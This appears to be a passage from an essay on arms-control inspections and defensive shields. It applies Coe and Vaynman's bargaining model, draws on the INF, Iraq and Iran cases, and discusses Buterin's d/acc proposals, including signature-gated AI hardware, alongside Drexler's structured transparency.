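δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

*S* is the total the two sides save by avoiding conflict, and the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off the host would be with the weapon than after being caught without it. δ is slightly below one because both sides value the future a little less than the present. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

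The security requirement concerns what each side could get by openly breaking the deal. The inspecting state could start a conflict using what its inspectors have learned, and the host could expel the inspectors and arm. If these two options are together worth more than everything the two states have to divide, no offer can satisfy both.

Coe and Vaynman's conditions can be applied to shields, although they don't discuss them. The following examples use invented numbers. The disputed goods are worth 100 points, and a host with the new weapon could secure 80 of those points. A host that arms gives up one point per period and has a 10% chance of success, and δ is 0.99.

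| | No shield | Shield, cheap conflict | Shield, costly arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| What conflict leaves the host | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| What conflict leaves the inspecting state | 60 | 46 | 30 |
| What conflict destroys | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, if inspections reveal no secrets | 17% | 44% | almost 0% |
| Most the inspecting state can gain from the secrets before the deal fails | 15 | 2 | 18 |

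A shield harms inspection most when it reduces what the host would lose from hostility. This happens in the second column, where the shield makes a deal much harder. The host has less to lose from being caught, so inspectors have to be better at catching it. It also has a better alternative to the deal, so even a small leak can make agreement impossible. In the third column, the shield protects the host just as well, but a breakdown leads to an expensive arms race. Both sides therefore gain more from a deal, and reaching one is at least as easy as it was without the shield.

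In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the host was arming, even if the host could quickly build a decisive weapon and the other side could respond only slowly and badly. With good enough monitoring, a host that cheats ends up where it would have been without a deal, and both sides lose the savings from the deal. On this account, leaks of other secrets are a more basic obstacle than weak penalties for cheating.

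This result assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain, that they can divide whatever they are disputing, and that inspectors can in principle watch every possible site. In practice, a host may overestimate its chances of success or want the weapon for prestige. The result still gives a precise reason to hide everything except the answer to the inspectors' question. Suppose that ordinary inspections of the host in the second column would detect cheating 70% of the time but expose secrets worth six points to the other side. No deal would be possible. If sealed measurements had the same chance of detecting cheating but exposed secrets worth only one point, a deal would become possible. This is the mechanism behind Drexler's claim that structured transparency widens the range of agreements states can negotiate.

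In the 1980s, the United States at first proposed to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles with inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. By then, the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were mostly hiding incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

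The sensor could protect a missile's design because the location of the plant was no secret. For some parts of a shield, location is the main secret. An inspector who visits a concealed command bunker or a mobile interceptor learns its location, even if every instrument there shows only a green light. The host can't move a bunker to a neutral building for testing, as it can a warhead. It could delay the visit until a mobile interceptor had moved on, but this would also give it time to remove any evidence of cheating.

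A thorough inspection of Iraq had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not have investigated the concealment without learning about how he was protected.

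Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector who reported only yes or no might solve this problem, but they warn that a state may doubt the inspector's impartiality or fear that its enemy has infiltrated the inspection team. The CIA infiltrated the United Nations teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to communicate with people plotting a coup. An AI inspector in a sealed machine would have no staff to infiltrate, but a spy might still be among the people who installed the machine or its sensors.

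The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but largely left out military bases, where inspectors might have learned what to bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise, arguing that Iran would probably have rejected anything more thorough. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed several of the inspected nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors soon afterwards. The attackers already knew where those sites were, so the bombing doesn't show that inspectors gave anything away. But it will make other states slower to believe that opening a site is safe.

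### What a refusal means

If inspectors can't get past a state's defences by force, other states may have to draw conclusions from its refusal to let them in. A refusal is stronger evidence of dangerous activity if innocent states would rarely refuse.

Suppose other states think there is a 10% chance the host is building a forbidden weapon, and that a guilty host would refuse an inspection 90% of the time. If the inspection would do an honest host almost no harm, perhaps only 10% of honest hosts would refuse, and a refusal would raise the chance of guilt to 50%. If the inspection would expose valuable secrets and 60% of honest hosts would refuse, a refusal would raise the chance only to 14%.

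The United States made this mistake with Iraq, when senior officials took Saddam's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that he might be protecting his own life. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman believe that inspections Saddam could safely have accepted would have prevented the 2003 war.

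They also reject the common explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, which was the Sandia panel's example of a host that might fail a test on purpose. They rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for this explanation and ample evidence against it. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

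Sealed measurements and managed access can therefore be valuable even when a host refuses them, because they make inspection less harmful to an honest host and so make refusal harder to excuse. A treaty could list the methods that every member accepts as safe and treat refusing them as grounds for suspicion. A host that objected to a particular inspection would have to propose another way to answer the same question. Even then, a refusal would justify peaceful penalties much more easily than an attack, since half of the refusing hosts in the better example are innocent.

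### Defences that need few secrets

Strong defences may also make a state more willing to admit inspectors. A state that fears bombing has to hide its factories and command posts, but if bombs can't reach them, a list of their locations is much less useful to an enemy. This holds only if the defences don't themselves depend on secrecy. Cryptographers try to design ciphers that remain secure when an attacker knows everything except the key. Inspection need not weaken defences with the same property, but it would weaken defences that rely on keeping a blind spot secret.

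Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, favours the more open kind of defence. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", he calls for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and gives Switzerland as an example. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of conflict that ends in rule by the strongest.

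He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers detect the new virus in the air, buildings already filter it, and laboratories everywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. Sensors share their readings by methods that hide who supplied them, and people's own software checks the proofs that these methods work. The disease dies out within two months without compulsory measures. Such defences would be easy to inspect, because air filters don't keep inspectors out of laboratories and a vaccine with a public design has no secret for them to steal. But the filters wouldn't stop a government from making another virus.

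Buterin accepts that defences may come too late if AI develops quickly, so he also considers a way to slow it down. Each piece of industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. In an emergency, the bodies could reduce the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two by withholding their signatures. Random inspections could check that the hardware contained the chip.

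Like other enforcing hardware, this would work in a well-defended state without anyone having to attack it, provided the state had let the chips in and left them intact. But Buterin wants the signatures to be the same for every device, so that no government can exempt its friends or its army. The three bodies therefore couldn't penalise one violator by switching off its devices without switching off everyone else's. He calls the idea a stopgap because he expects what needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

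Buterin prefers equal limits to a strategy associated with the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the United States would race to a decisive lead and then make China accept restrictions. He thinks that strategy could combine the dangers of an arms race with those of concentrated power. It would also fail if China completed its shield first.

Drexler hopes states can escape arms races by building forces that are good at defending their own territory but bad at attacking anyone else's. Each state could then protect itself without frightening its rivals into arming, and better verification could help states shift to such forces. He cites as a precedent the agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to allow surveillance flights over each other's military sites, with limits on how often the aircraft flew and what their cameras could record.

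A shield can also help an attacker. A state that can stop its enemy's missiles may feel free to strike first, which is the main reason the two superpowers restricted missile defences in 1972. If one state finished its shield years before its rival, the rival would have good reason to fear an attack until its own was ready. Inspectors would therefore need to check the host's offensive weapons as well as the shield, and the two sides would have to build their defences at a similar pace. Drexler proposes a direction for research and does not work out this transition.

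### Consent and the people who write the rules

None of these methods can be used on a state that wants no agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals have to be seriously open to a deal before they worry about enforcement, and that today they don't seem to be. Each side would like the benefits of cooperation but also wants the best possible terms. A state that expects to be stronger next year may prefer to wait, and one that is still building its defences has a particularly good reason to do so.

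Uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*. The Soviet reversal on inspections in the 1980s fits this pattern. These opportunities can appear unexpectedly. If they are also brief, it would help to have tested methods ready beforehand, because negotiators won't have ten years to wait for a suitable detector.

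An agreement may also be easier to reach before the shield is complete, while the host still has something to fear. But it may not last, since the host can expel the inspectors once the shield works. The members could discourage expulsion by tying inspections to continuing benefits, such as access to one another's vaccines, chips and markets. How well this works would again depend on how much the host needs what the other members offer.

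Some rulers are also less willing than others to consent to inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do the least harm to governments in countries where a free press already reports on the government and private firms own the relevant sites. A dictator may have to hide corruption, a weak economy or disloyal officers. Missile defences don't protect a ruler from a coup, so Saddam Hussein would have had much the same reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even if no bomb could have reached them.

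Even a willing government may write rules that protect itself. Buterin expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, and the companies that work closely with them, from any AI safety law. He also thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, so the exemption would cover the most dangerous activity. His broader objection to central control is that "the center is often itself the source of risk." A treaty that protects foreigners from a state's weapons also might not protect the people who live in that state.

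Exemptions do more harm than their size suggests, because the government that negotiates them also decides where to put any forbidden programme. Suppose a treaty covers 95% of a country's laboratories and exempts the 5% that belong to the armed forces. If the programme's location were random, inspectors would lose only a twentieth of their chance of finding it, but the government will choose a laboratory that they can't enter.
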